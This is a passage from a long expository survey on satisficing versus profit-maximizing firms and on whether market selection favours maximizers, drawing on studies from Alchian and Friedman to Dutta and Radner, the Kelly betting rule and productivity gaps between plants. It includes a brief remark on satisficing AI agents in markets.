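| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 8.6% | 7.8% | 7.3% | 6.5% |
| 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 | 9.0% | 8.4% | 8.0% | 7.5% |

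A firm that ignores its rivals ends up content with 6%. A firm that watches them closely settles on a target of 7.5%, keeps missing it, and so never stops looking for improvements. Competition can therefore push a satisficer to do better without driving it out of business, provided it compares itself with others.

Firms may not compare themselves with competitors until late. Blettner and colleagues (2015) followed news magazines over several years and found that the magazines based their targets largely on their own past performance. According to Artinger and colleagues, the magazines began to focus on competitors' results only when they were close to bankruptcy. By then a firm probably has little slack for a wide search.

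The rule also raises the target slowly when things go well. If the firm in the example had earned 14% instead of 6%, its target would have risen only to 11%. A firm that has a few lucky years can build up a lot of slack before its target catches up.

### Telling satisficers from maximizers

The organisation researcher Theresa Lant tested the theory in 1992 with a management game that companies use for training. Teams of MBA students and executives made and sold two types of product over several rounds and set their own sales targets. Their targets fit a rule based on past targets and results better than a model in which the teams made the best possible forecast. Mezias, Chen and Murphy (2002) found a similar pattern among decision makers at a financial services company.

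In *Rationalizing Organizational Change*, Sakhartov and Folta (2013) used a simulation to demonstrate a weakness that many of these studies share. Their artificial firms had no aspiration levels and always chose the strategy with the highest expected result, yet standard tests were very likely to diagnose them as satisficers. Sakhartov and Folta list the studies by Lant and by Mezias and colleagues among several well-known ones whose results may reflect maximizing. They conclude only that the researchers had not ruled out maximizing, not that the studies are wrong.

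Maximizers can look like satisficers because they also respond to bad results. Suppose a maximizing firm expects 10% from its current product and 8% from another. After a year at 6%, it lowers its forecast for the current product to 7% and switches. A satisficer with a target of 10% may well switch after the same bad year. Someone who sees only the results and product changes can't tell whether the firm was maximizing or satisficing.

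Maximizers and satisficers are easier to tell apart in a good year. If a firm's current product earns 11% and a new one promises 15%, a maximizer switches, while a satisficer with a target of 10% keeps the current one. But to use this test, a researcher has to know what other options the firm had, and company records seldom list options that managers never considered.

Lant did compare the two explanations directly, but only for how teams set their targets. Her comparison didn't cover the theory's main prediction, that firms change course when they miss a target. Under some conditions, the two models also predicted the targets about equally well. Statistical studies of this kind are therefore modest evidence that firms satisfice. Researchers can get stronger evidence by also recording the available prices or asking managers how they decided.

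### Car dealers who wait for their price

Artinger and Gigerenzer (2025), in *How heuristic pricing shapes the aggregate market*, followed two models of used BMW on a large German website for 15 months from December 2010. They collected complete price histories for 16,356 cars from 628 dealers, and grouped cars that matched on 27 attributes, such as mileage and warranty. They also interviewed 55 dealers.

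A car dealer's asking price works as an aspiration level. The dealer sells to the first customer willing to pay it, and lowers it if nobody will. On average, dealers started a little below the middle of the price range for matching cars. Only about 12% started at or near the lowest price.

About half of the dealers then waited a fixed time before each cut, 24 days on average. Another 27% waited about 47 days before the first cut and somewhat less before each later one. Among dealers who changed their prices, the average cut was 3.4%. With cuts of that size, a car listed at €25,000 would cost €24,150 after 24 days and about €23,330 after 48. Half of the cars were gone within 21 days, so many probably sold before their first cut.

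The study reports that 97% of dealers used an aspiration level, but this includes the 19% who never changed a price. A fixed price is consistent with many habits besides satisficing. The 78% of dealers who visibly waited and then cut their prices offered 95% of the cars.

Under the waiting rule, a dealer may charge different prices for two practically identical cars because one has stood on the lot longer. The study calls this the "cheap twin paradox". For 14% of the cars, the same dealer was offering a matching car at another price on the same day. A dealer who regularly worked out the best price for that type of car would have little reason to do this, so these pairs are good evidence that dealers follow a rule. In the interviews, 88% of dealers said they reconsider prices at fixed intervals.

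Dealers adjusted the rule to local conditions, waiting about 3% less before changing a price for each additional competitor in the region. This makes sense because a dealer in a busy market finds out sooner that a price is too high. But the local market explained only about 3% of the variation in waiting times, so dealers differed mostly for other reasons.

Artinger and Gigerenzer estimate that the dealers made an 18% profit per car, and that they would have made 7% with the strategy from the economic model that best describes this market as a whole, in which each seller picks prices at random within a range. The estimates are rough because the researchers saw the last advertised price, not what the customer paid, and took the dealers' costs from industry figures.

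Random pricing is also a weak benchmark. The model behind it was meant to explain why prices differ across a market, and few people would recommend it to a car dealer. A fairer test would compare the dealers' rule with software that keeps recalculating prices from current demand, which the study leaves to future research. The dealers' rule may be very good, but the evidence shows only that it beat one theoretical alternative.

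### Developers who want 20 percent

Property investors describe even simpler rules. Berg (2014), in *Success from satisficing and imitation*, asked business owners how they had chosen their locations. Berg's 2010 draft covers 49 owners and senior managers in the Dallas area, all of whom had risked their own money.

Most people in the study had considered very few places, and they had often found them by chance. One prominent developer noticed a large empty tract of land on the way to play golf. The developer liked it and calculated that it would return at least 20% a year within two or three years, which was enough to go ahead. Investors in petrol stations and convenience stores wanted at least 10% a year within one or two years. Owners of shopping malls wanted to fill 80% of the space within a year.

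An economist might reply that these owners were maximizing, because looking at more sites would have cost more than it was worth. A few of the owners said something like this. Berg answers that none of them had quantified the cost or benefit of searching further. Calculating the best time to stop would also take a lot of effort, which is what stopping early is meant to save.

This shows that the owners didn't calculate the best rule, but experience may still have led them to a good one. In the earlier price-quote example, a buyer who found the threshold of 86.3 by chance would do as well as one who calculated it.

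A maximizing firm can also use a fixed hurdle. If it can borrow as much as it likes at 8%, it makes the most profit by accepting every safe project that returns more than 8%. The developer's decision to stop looking is better evidence of satisficing, since the same money might have bought a more profitable site a few miles away.

Berg also found that owners who used less information were more likely to earn the return they had expected. This measure favours modest goals, because an owner who expects 10% and earns 12% succeeds, while one who expects 25% and earns 20% fails. Berg sought out well-placed business people, so the sample probably contains few owners whose quick decisions ruined them.

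### One price for every store

Supermarkets provide stronger evidence that firms forgo profit. In *Uniform Pricing in US Retail Chains*, DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2017) studied sales of 1,365 products at 9,415 stores belonging to 64 food chains between 2006 and 2014. A typical chain has stores in rich and poor areas, some with no competitor nearby and others with nine, so the most profitable price varies from store to store.

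Their model calculates it from the elasticity of demand, *η*, which is the percentage change in sales when the price rises by 1%. The best price is

cost × *η* / (1 + *η*).

At a store where a 1% price rise reduces sales by 2.81%, a product that costs the chain $1.00 should sell for $1.55 to maximize profit. Where sales fall by only 2.22%, it should sell for $1.82, which is 17% more. These elasticities are typical of a chain's most and least price-sensitive stores, excluding the most extreme tenth at each end. Prices at such stores actually differed by an average of 0.4%.

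DellaVigna and Gentzkow estimate that the median chain could earn another $16.1 million a year by setting the best price in each store. That is 1.6% of revenue, a large sum for supermarkets, which typically keep only a few cents of each dollar of sales as profit.

The estimate depends on how customers respond to a lasting price difference. Weekly sales may be a poor guide to this because, for example, people stock up during a sale and buy less afterwards. To check, the researchers studied 114 stores that changed chains. The stores quickly adopted the new owner's prices, and the long-run effect on sales was closely related to the short-run estimates for the same stores. This makes the estimate more credible, though it is still a comparison with a simplified model.

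The study doesn't show directly that the chains satisfice, because nobody recorded their profit targets. People in the industry mainly attributed uniform prices to inertia among managers and to fear that customers would resent paying more than people elsewhere. DellaVigna and Gentzkow suspect that inertia matters more. That would fit Cyert and March's theory, in which managers who reach their targets with a single price list don't look for a better one.

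However, the chains are giving up less than $16.1 million, and perhaps nothing, if customers would resent local prices or if the chains can't measure local demand precisely enough to set the right prices. Uniform prices may also soften competition, much as managers known to keep prices high did in the earlier delegation example.

Even if the loss is real, it may not put a chain at a disadvantage, because most of its large rivals set prices the same way and give up profit too. The habit could therefore last a long time but become costly once a serious competitor dropped it.

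### Sellers in a laboratory

Experimenters can ask participants what they are aiming for, whereas field studies have to infer managers' aims. In *Satisficing in sales competition* (Berninghaus, Güth and colleagues, 2009), 128 students acted as sellers in two-firm markets for 24 rounds. The price equalled the demand level minus the total quantity sold, and the demand level was 12, 24 or 48 with equal probability. For each demand level, the students chose a quantity, predicted their rival's quantity and named a profit that would satisfy them.

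Suppose the price is 24 minus the total number of units sold, and a seller expects its rival to sell 6 units. If the seller also sells 6, the price is 12 and its profit is 72, which meets a target of 60 but not a target of 80. A maximizer would instead sell 9 units, which earns 81, and would set 81 as its target.

In the first 12 rounds, a computer program made the students revise their quantity, prediction or target until every target was achievable. Two thirds of these revisions changed the target, and only about 17% changed the seller's own quantity. Cyert and March's firms lower their targets when searching has failed, but most of these students lowered theirs first, probably because that required no new calculation. A manager may not be able to do this if an owner sets the target.

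In the other 12 rounds, the students could keep targets that were out of reach, but more than 60% of them chose achievable targets in every round. They were satisficing by the study's definition, which also covers maximizers. Only about 3% of the students chose the best quantities given what they expected from their rival and also aimed for the full profit.

About 70% of the satisficing students set profit targets lower, at all three levels of demand, than what their own choices would earn. The payment rule encouraged this because it often paid students the target they had reached instead of their actual profit, which made a modest target safer. Güth and colleagues found similarly low targets in a follow-up experiment where this motive was weaker, so the payment rule is probably not the whole explanation.

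The students also risked little by being unambitious, since no seller could go bankrupt or lose the market to a rival. When demand was strong, they sold less than the 16 units each that standard theory predicts, and this may even have raised their profits when both sellers did it. Two sellers earn 256 each if both sell 16 units, but 288 each if both sell only 12.

### When a simple rule does better

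Firms don't necessarily give anything up by satisficing. Artinger and colleagues divide the research into two traditions that reach different conclusions because they study different kinds of decision.

The first tradition studies decisions under risk, where people know all the options, outcomes and probabilities, so a satisficer can at best match the optimum. The laboratory market is close to this case because the students knew the three possible levels of demand and how likely each was. They had to guess what their rivals would do, but most failed to choose the best quantity even given their own guesses.

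The second tradition studies uncertainty, where some outcomes are unforeseeable, and intractable problems, which are clearly defined but too large to solve. A delivery driver who has to visit 50 cities can choose among more than 10⁶² routes. Picking the nearest unvisited city as each next stop usually gives a decent route within seconds. In such cases a firm can't find the optimum, so it has to choose among imperfect methods.

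A simple method can then beat an elaborate one, even if the elaborate one costs nothing to use. The reason is that the error of a forecast has three parts:

error = bias² + variance + noise.

*Bias* is how far a method's forecasts are off on average. *Variance* is how much they would change if the method had learned from a different sample of cases. *Noise* is the part of the error that no method can remove. A simple rule often has more bias because it ignores relevant facts, but it has less variance because it has less to estimate.

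Suppose a dealer forecasts what customers will pay from *n* past sales. A simple rule has a squared bias of 9 and a variance of 40/*n*, while an elaborate method has no bias and a variance of 200/*n*. With 10 past sales, the expected squared error, leaving out noise, is 13 for the simple rule and 20 for the elaborate method. With 50 sales, the errors are 9.8 and 4. The elaborate method has the smaller error from 18 sales onward.

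This may be why the car dealers' rule works well. On a given day, a group of matching BMWs typically contained only three or four offers, so a dealer had little data to learn from. A supermarket chain with records of millions of sales is more likely to benefit from an elaborate method, although estimates for a single store and product can still be imprecise.

Comparisons on real data show a similar pattern. Managers often assume that customers will buy again if they have bought something within a set number of days. Wübben and von Wangenheim (2008) found that this rule predicted as well as or better than a statistical model in three industries, although they had set out to show that the model was better. In another study, a rule that counted the strengths and weaknesses of young companies classified 83% of them correctly, compared with 79% for a linear statistical model. The advantage of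 simple rules depends on having little data. In Şimşek and Buckmann's (2015) tests on 63 datasets, it disappeared as the number of examples grew.

Artinger and colleagues count such rules as satisficing because they use thresholds, but a simple method is different from a modest goal. A firm that sends catalogues only to recent customers may be trying to make as much money as it can with a crude forecast. If it does well, that supports using crude forecasts, but it doesn't show that firms can safely stop at a good-enough profit. The car dealers are similar, since they start with a high price and lower it slowly.

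The distinction matters for the claim that markets remove satisficers. If BMW dealers survive because their rule earns more than the alternatives, they survive for the same reason a successful maximizer would, so they are not evidence that worse performers can survive in a market. The supermarkets are better evidence of that, if they really do give up 1.6% of revenue. The property developers could belong to either group, because nobody knows what the sites they never looked at would have earned.

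## Whether selection favours maximizers in economic theory

Most economic models assume that firms maximize profit, although studies of how managers make decisions gave this assumption little support. If competition eliminated every firm that did not maximize profit, the assumption would hold regardless of how managers made decisions. Economists have argued since 1950 about whether competition must eventually eliminate such firms. A supermarket chain, for example, can give up 1.6% of its revenue year after year if its rivals do much the same.

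### Surviving and maximizing

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), Armen Alchian made the selection argument without claiming that survivors maximize anything. He asked what maximizing profit could mean for a firm that can't foresee the results of its choices. Suppose one plan earns 10 on average but may lose 20, while another earns 8 on average and can't lose anything. Each plan has a range of possible profits, so neither simply maximizes profit, and which one a firm prefers depends on its attitude to risk.

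Alchian argued that profitable firms survive and loss-making firms disappear, whatever their managers were trying to do. In his example, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Soon the only travellers still moving are on that road. They picked it by luck, though an observer might think they had planned ahead.

Long survival can also be due to luck. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which a million pairs of Parisians toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who lost the first toss draws level. About a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. If players left the game to their heirs, about a dozen pairs would still be playing after a thousand years.

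Managers also learn. They copy what successful firms seem to have in common, such as a customary markup, and some find improvements by accident when they copy imperfectly. But Alchian doubted that trial and error leads to the best possible result. A near-sighted grasshopper on a pile of rocks can climb to the top of its own rock, but it may have to go down again to reach the top of the pile. Alchian also pointed out that a firm doesn't need the best possible result to survive. It only has to beat its actual rivals, so a satisficer can survive if they do worse.

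Milton Friedman drew a much stronger conclusion in 1953. He argued that a firm prospers and expands when its behaviour happens to match what a well-informed maximizer would do, while other firms lose resources and can continue only with outside money. In his view, economists may therefore treat the survivors as if they maximized expected returns. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) describes a similar claim by Stephen Enke, who wrote in 1951 that active competition leaves only firms that come close to the optimum through luck or skill.

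Sidney Winter examined Friedman's claim in a doctoral dissertation, published as *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964). The dissertation used simple formal models of an industry in which some firms grow and others shrink. In *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* (2016), Winter recalls that Friedman's conclusion depended on several unstated assumptions. Winter also tried to identify the circumstances in which selection could favour maximizers, according to Hodgson's *Optimisation and Evolution* (1994).

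Whether selection favours maximizers depends on several assumptions. Selection can work only on habits that last. If a firm hits on the most profitable price by chance and picks another at random next year, this year's success does nothing to spread the good price. The firms with the best habits must also use their profits to expand, because otherwise they put no pressure on other firms. And the best habit must remain the best as the market changes. In their 1982 book on economic evolution, Winter and Richard Nelson warned that the ranking of decision rules by profit may change with market conditions. Maximizers do come to dominate in one of the book's models, but that model keeps prices fixed and gives every firm the same technology, so one rule is always the best.

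Winter (1971) returned to the problem in *Satisficing, Selection, and the Innovating Remnant*, with a selection model of a competitive industry. Suppose, for example, that every firm in an industry is content to cover its costs of 8 a unit, and the price is also 8. An undiscovered method would cost only 6, but every firm meets its aspiration level, so none looks for it and the price stays at 8. If one firm stumbles on the better method and expands, the price starts to fall. The other firms make losses and begin the kind of search that Cyert and March described, until they either find the method too or close. The industry ends up looking as if every firm had minimized costs, although only one had to find the better method and none had to be a maximizer.

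### When firms grow only from their own profits

In *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, Blume and Easley (2002) separated two claims that Friedman's argument conflates: that firms which don't maximize profit disappear, and that the market then works as economists' standard models predict.

In their basic model, each firm has a single owner and can't borrow or sell shares. It buys inputs today and sells the output tomorrow. The owner spends part of the revenue and leaves the rest in the firm to buy the next round of inputs. Nothing random happens, and the owners foresee prices correctly.

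Under these conditions, a maximizer drives out a non-maximizing rival if three further things are true. Both owners must discount future consumption at the same rate. Each extra dollar the rival invests must earn no more than the dollars before it. The maximizer's revenue from any given investment must never be lower than the rival's, and must exceed it by at least some fixed percentage infinitely often. A rival can therefore survive a few early mistakes if it stops making them.

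A less efficient firm can outgrow a maximizer if its owner is more patient and reinvests more of the revenue. Suppose a maximizer turns each dollar into $1.10 over a year and its owner reinvests 90% of the revenue. A less efficient firm makes only $1.06, but its owner reinvests 95%. Each year, the first firm's capital is multiplied by 1.10 × 0.90 = 0.99 and the second's by 1.06 × 0.95 = 1.007. If they start at the same size, the less efficient firm is about 2.3 times as large after 50 years. An inefficient firm also survives if it is the only producer of some good, because if it shrank towards nothing, the price of its product would rise until it was profitable even with bad management.

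The second claim fails even in this simple setting. One of Blume and Easley's examples has four firms that turn the same input into different mixtures of two goods.

| Firm | Good X from one unit of input | Good Y from one unit of input |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Efficient production uses only firms 1 and 2. For instance, splitting a unit of input 30:70 between them gives 0.335 of X and 0.73 of Y, more of both goods than firm 4 makes. But if consumers strongly want the two goods together, like left and right shoes, firms 1 and 2 lose all their capital and only the inefficient firms survive.

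This happens because prices keep swinging. When the X producers have too much capital, they produce so much that the price of X collapses and they take heavy losses. In the next period there is too much Y. Firms 3 and 4 are less specialised, so the swings hurt them less. A firm that gains 50% and then loses 40% has an average return of 5% a period, but it ends with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 times its starting capital. A firm that gains 5% and then loses 4% averages only 0.5% but ends with 1.008 times its starting capital.

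Even a newcomer with firm 1's technology and a third of all the capital loses everything when it enters a market that firms 3 and 4 occupy. If firms 1 and 2 merged, the combined firm could balance its output and drive the others out. The example depends on consumers having rather extreme tastes, and the efficient firms win when tastes are milder. But it disproves the claim that selection always favours the most efficient producers.

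Blume and Easley found that Friedman's argument becomes either trivial or false when firms can raise money from investors, even though investors have reason to avoid badly run firms. If every investor has perfect foresight, nobody ever funds an inefficient firm, so selection has none to remove. If some investors have wrong expectations, they can keep an inefficient firm open for as long as their money lasts, which may be forever. In one example, a better-informed investor drives out a misguided one only if they start with more than 99.94% of the wealth. Blume and Easley built that example to make selection fail, and the misguided investor loses under other investment rules. Investors who always predict prices correctly, including the effects of other people's mistakes, also win in examples of this kind, but Blume and Easley thought nobody could be expected to predict that well.

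### A profit maximizer that is certain to fail

Luck matters more in real business than in any of these models. *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (Dutta and Radner, 1999) includes luck and reaches the opposite of Friedman's conclusion. In its model, every firm that maximizes expected profit eventually goes bankrupt, and after a long time almost no surviving firms are profit maximizers.

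A firm in this model has a stock of capital, which works like a cash reserve. Random earnings and losses continuously change the reserve. The manager can pay out any part of it at any time but can't put money back, and the firm goes bankrupt as soon as the reserve reaches zero.

Dutta and Radner define profit as the expected total of all payouts to investors, with later payouts discounted at the market rate of interest. They chose this definition because a manager who maximized earnings would never pay investors anything, since payouts shorten the firm's expected life without raising its earnings.

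A dollar left in the firm's cash reserve makes bankruptcy less likely. This protection is worth most when the reserve is almost empty, and less as it fills. At some level, which Dutta and Radner call *b**, another dollar in the reserve is worth exactly a dollar to the owners. A maximizer therefore pays out nothing while the reserve is below *b**, and pays out any excess above it.

Suppose earnings average *m* a year with variance *s* (the square of the standard deviation, a measure of how much they vary), and the interest rate is *r*. The critical level is

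*b** = 2 ln(*λ*/*θ*) / (*λ* + *θ*),

where *θ* and −*λ* are the two solutions for *x* of

½*sx*² + *mx* − *r* = 0.

For a firm that earns $1 million a year on average, with a standard deviation of $2 million and an interest rate of 10%, *θ* is about 0.085 and *λ* about 0.585. The firm should keep a reserve of up to $5.74 million and pay out anything above that.

This rule makes failure certain because the reserve never grows beyond *b**, so a long enough run of losses can always wipe it out, and the risk does not fall over time. If such a run had a 1% chance each year, the firm would have a 37% chance of lasting 100 years and a 0.7% chance of lasting 500. The firm in the example lasts 27.5 years on average if it starts with a full reserve. At an interest rate of 5%, its owners are more willing to wait for their money, so it keeps a reserve of up to $8.4 million and lasts about 121 years on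 average.

When the maximizer can choose among projects and its reserve is nearly empty, it picks the one with the highest average earnings relative to their variance, as a manager who cared only about survival would. It takes more risk as the reserve fills, and at *b** it picks the project with the highest average earnings, whatever the risk.

A firm that pays out a fixed amount *w* each year, less than it earns on average, has a reserve that tends to grow without limit. If it starts with a reserve of *y*, its chance of surviving forever is

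1 − exp(−2(*m* − *w*)*y*/*s*).

If the firm pays out $0.8 million a year and has a reserve of $5.74 million, it has a 56% chance of eventually failing. If it is lucky and the reserve grows to $20 million, that chance drops to 14%, and at $50 million it is below 1%. A firm that survives long enough to build a large reserve will therefore probably never fail.

The next table compares payout rules for the example firm, starting with $5.74 million and an interest rate of 10%.

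| Payout rule | Chance of surviving forever | Expected value of payouts | Value per dollar invested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything above $5.74 million | 0% | $10.0 million | $1.74 |
| $0.9 million a year | 25% | $6.9 million | $1.19 |
| $0.8 million a year | 44% | $6.4 million | $1.11 |
| $0.5 million a year | 76% | $4.4 million | $0.77 |

### Why investors fund the survivors

To raise money, a firm has to offer investors only as much as they can get elsewhere. The maximizer is therefore not the only firm that can raise money, even though investors would rather have $1.74 than $1.11 for each dollar. If they can get $1.10 elsewhere, the firms that pay out $0.8 or $0.9 million a year can attract funds, but the one that pays $0.5 million can't.

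The market return is usually below what the best firms could pay. Dutta and Radner prove this for two cases. In one, firms differ in productivity, and there are too few of the most productive firms to absorb all the available capital. In the other, starting a firm involves no sunk costs. In both cases, the more productive firms can meet the market return without maximizing profit.

Investors don't have to lose anything when a firm holds money back. Suppose a manager copies the maximizer's decisions but passes only 63% of the payouts to investors, which gives them the required $1.10. A maximizing manager would take the other 37% as personal income, but this manager gives up that income and leaves the money in the firm. The firm may then still have money after a run of losses that would have ruined the maximizer. If it does, the manager can switch to small, steady payouts, which give the firm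 some chance of lasting forever.

Maximizers still end up outnumbered when new firms keep entering. Suppose 100 firms that follow the maximizer's rule open each year, along with 100 that pay out $0.8 million. The maximizers live 27.5 years on average, so their number levels off at about 2,750. About 44 of each year's steady payers never fail, so the number of permanent survivors keeps growing and exceeds the number of maximizers within 63 years. At an interest rate of 5%, with both groups starting with the larger reserve, this could take around 210 years, which is a long time for a prediction about the real economy.

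The model depends heavily on bankruptcy being final. If a bankrupt firm could always raise new money cheaply, the maximizers would survive. Dutta and Radner reply that maximizers would have to raise money repeatedly, and would eventually give up if the cost kept rising. The model also leaves out takeovers. A buyer might acquire a firm with an oversized reserve and pay the money out, though takeovers can be so expensive that buyers leave many such firms alone.

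Their result also fails if others can copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit. Investors then fund only copies that maximize profit. Any delay in copying restores the result. Software is much easier to copy than a factory, so this exception matters more for AI systems than for the firms Dutta and Radner had in mind.

A maximizing firm can also be the better investment for its owners even if it eventually fails. They expected $10 million from it, compared with $6.4 million from the steady payer, and they took the money out before the firm failed. They could use it to start another firm with the same rule. The steady payer may survive with a huge reserve that nobody ever spends.

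The survivors aren't necessarily satisficers either. The fixed payout looks like satisficing, since the manager meets a target and doesn't ask for more. But Dutta and Radner leave open what their other managers want, and some may be maximizers with a different objective. For example, a manager who wanted the highest possible chance of survival would also be optimizing strongly, by paying out nothing and always choosing the highest average earnings relative to their variance.

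### Survivors by number and by wealth

Dutta and Sundaram (2001), in *Survival and the Art of Profit Maximization*, studied these survival seekers directly. In their model, members of two groups repeatedly meet at random, and the wealth each member brings to a meeting affects whether it goes bankrupt there. Members of one group try to maximize their expected profit from each meeting, while members of the other try to maximize only their chance of avoiding bankruptcy. The groups are otherwise identical, and everyone knows the rule for bankruptcy.

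Neither group disappears. The survival seekers always make up more than half of the population, and their share can approach 100%. But the profit maximizers always hold at least half of the wealth, and that share can also approach 100%. For example, if a market contained 900 survival seekers with $1 million each and 100 maximizers with $30 million each, the maximizers would be 10% of the firms and own 77% of the wealth.

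Selection in this market favours caution if measured by the number of firms, and profit if measured by the money they hold. The numbers in the example are invented, but each group leads on one of these measures throughout the model.

All this assumes that some managers put survival ahead of profit. In *Survival versus Profit Maximization in a Dynamic Stochastic Experiment* (2014), the economist Ryan Oprea tested whether people do so. Participants managed a cash reserve that rose and fell at random, much like the one in Dutta and Radner's model. They could withdraw earnings at any time, but withdrawing too much exposed them to bankruptcy.

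Participants moved decisively towards the most profitable policy in versions of the game where it also gave a high chance of survival. When maximizing profit meant accepting a high risk of bankruptcy, they kept too much cash to maximize their earnings, even as they gained experience. The design ruled out ordinary risk aversion as the reason, and the bias remained when Oprea changed the feedback, the numbers and the way the game was described.

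The experiment supports Dutta and Radner's most important assumption, that enough managers hold back more money than a maximizer would. The bias towards survival was widespread among participants, which suggests that such managers wouldn't be rare. But participants didn't compete with one another or have shareholders who could replace them, so the claim that cautious firms succeed in a market still rests on theory.

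### Maximizing profit or growth

Maximizing expected wealth can make a firm unlikely to survive. Suppose a firm can repeatedly stake any share of its wealth on a bet that it wins 60% of the time, and a win pays as much as the stake. Staking everything each round maximizes its expected wealth, which grows by 20% a round and reaches 6.2 times the starting amount after 10 rounds. But the firm is ruined the first time it loses, and its chance of winning 10 times in a row is 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%.

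If the firm stakes a share *f* of its wealth in every round, its long-run growth rate per round is

0.6 ln(1 + *f*) + 0.4 ln(1 − *f*),

which is highest at *f* = 0.2. The table gives wealth as a multiple of the starting amount.

| Share staked each round | Expected wealth after 10 rounds | Wealth after 6 wins and 4 losses | Wealth after 60 wins and 40 losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.22 | 1.16 | 4.5 |
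| 20% | 1.48 | 1.22 | 7.5 |
| 40% | 2.16 | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| 100% | 6.19 | 0 | 0 |

A firm that stakes 40% of its wealth has higher expected wealth than one that stakes 20%, but it slowly shrinks if it wins at the expected rate. The average is higher because a few of the firms that stake 40% win unusually often.

Suppose 1,000 firms stake all their wealth each round and another 1,000 stake 20% of theirs, each on its own bets. After 10 rounds, about six firms in the first group survive, each with 1,024 times its starting wealth. Together they probably own more than the entire second group. After 20 rounds, there is a 96% chance that no firm in the first group survives. The group's expected total wealth is now larger than ever, but all of it comes from the 4% chance that at least one firm has won 20 times in a row and become about a million times richer.

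The 20% stake follows the Kelly rule, a way of betting that John Kelly worked out in 1956. A firm that follows this rule is also a maximizer, but it maximizes growth instead of expected profit. Blume and Easley conjectured that when luck is involved, selection among firms similarly favours rules with the highest expected logarithm of revenue. This fits the earlier example of the four firms, where a high average return did not help a firm whose capital kept swinging up and down.

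In financial markets, unlike in a bet with fixed odds, the traders' own choices set the prices. In their later survey, Blume and Easley explain that the expected growth of a trader's share of total wealth still determines who wins. That growth depends on how much traders save and how they invest. A perfectly rational trader may prefer a safer portfolio than the one that grows fastest, and can then lose to traders whose irrational rules happen to produce faster growth.

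Blume and Easley report stronger support for Friedman when markets are complete, where people can trade insurance against every possible event. If all traders in such markets are equally patient, only those with accurate beliefs survive, whatever their attitude to risk. This can fail in incomplete markets. For example, if overoptimistic traders bid up an asset's price, rational traders may sensibly save less, and their wealth then shrinks.

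### What the models assume

These results all depend on who competes with whom, and selection may do very little to a firm without rivals. Leoni (2008), in *Monopolistic Trades, Accuracy of Beliefs and the Persistence of Long-Run Profit*, studied a monopolist that buys contracts to protect itself against changes in input prices. If it misjudges how likely those changes are, it buys the wrong contracts and earns less. Larger errors reduce its long-run profit further, but the profit stays above zero unless the errors are unlimited.

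When other firms can enter, however, if one entrant learns to predict accurately and the monopolist doesn't, the monopolist's profit almost certainly falls towards zero and the accurate firm takes over the market. Firms in this model differ only in their beliefs, so the model can't show whether a monopolist could make up for bad forecasts with a better product. Still, it suggests that many profitable years don't prove a monopolist is safe, since a single capable rival may end them.

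The models also differ in how firms get money and in the kinds of firm they start with.

| Model | Competition | Financing | Variety among firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blume and Easley, basic model | Firms sell in shared markets, and their output changes prices | Retained earnings only | At least one maximizer for each technology |
| Dutta and Radner | Firms compete for investors but not for customers | Investors at the start, then retained earnings | Some productive firms that hold back more than a maximizer |
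| Dutta and Sundaram | Repeated meetings between random opponents | Each firm's own wealth | Profit maximizers and survival seekers |
| Leoni | None, or rivals that choose how much to produce | Retained earnings | Firms with more or less accurate beliefs |

The second row shows a serious gap. In Dutta and Radner's model, a steady payer never loses a customer to a maximizer, so it can safely be cautious. In a market like the earlier contract contest, a cautious firm might have no earnings to save. Dutta and Radner mention preliminary work on competition for customers, which suggested that maximizers need not win there but aren't certain to fail either. A large reserve could help in a price war, because the firm with more cash can bear losses for longer.

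Variety matters because selection can't favour a kind of firm that nobody has started. Friedman's conclusion holds only if some firms are maximizers, and Dutta and Radner's holds only if some cautious firms are productive enough to attract investors. If every firm satisfices, the best satisficer wins, as in Alchian's race. Researchers have to measure how many firms real markets remove, and how quickly.

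It also matters whether success means staying in business or holding a large share of the wealth. Suppose a cautious firm stakes 10% of its wealth on each round of the betting game. It never goes bankrupt, and its wealth grows by about 1.5% a round in the long run. A rival that stakes 20% grows by about 2%. If both start with equal wealth and win 60% of 1,000 rounds, the cautious firm ends up millions of times richer than it began, but the rival ends up about 160 times as rich as the cautious firm. The cautious firm survives, but it holds less than 1% of their combined wealth.

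The same distinction applies to the objection against mild optimization. Some buyers could keep using satisficing AI agents indefinitely, as long as those agents earn enough to cover their costs. But a small group of maximizers might still hold nearly all the money, so this would do little to reassure someone concerned about which systems control most of it.

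## How strictly real markets remove weaker firms

Efficient and inefficient firms often coexist in the same industry for years. Records of individual factories show large differences in efficiency within industries. These differences would be small if competition quickly removed every firm that fell short of the best.

*Productivity* is the amount of output a business gets from its inputs. Economists usually compare *total factor productivity*, which counts labour, machinery and materials together, so that a factory doesn't look efficient just because it has more machines per worker. Syverson's review of this research, *What Determines Productivity?* (2010), reports that in a typical American manufacturing industry with 100 plants, the tenth best plant makes about 1.92 times as much as the tenth worst from the same measured inputs.

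The industries in these comparisons are narrow. *Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2010) reports that the gap is about as large among American makers of block ice, white bread and oak flooring, whose products hardly differ. Other countries have wider gaps. Fox and Smeets found an average ratio of 3.27 across eight Danish manufacturing and service industries, and Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow (2009) found ratios above 5 in China and India. But these ratios exaggerate the differences between countries, because Hsieh and Klenow's method also gives a larger gap for the United States than Syverson's does.

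Some of the productivity gap is temporary. A plant that is unusually productive one year keeps, on average, 60% to 80% of its advantage the next. If the advantage kept fading at that rate, most of it would be gone within five years. But the same figures could come from lasting differences combined with one-year flukes, such as a broken machine or an accounting error. In that case, the gap would shrink once and then stay the same size.

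| Ratio between the tenth best and the tenth worst plant | At the start | After one year | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage fades by 40% a year | 1.92 | 1.48 | 1.05 |
| Advantage fades by 20% a year | 1.92 | 1.68 | 1.24 |
| 30% of the advantage is a fluke and the rest lasts | 1.92 | 1.58 | 1.58 |

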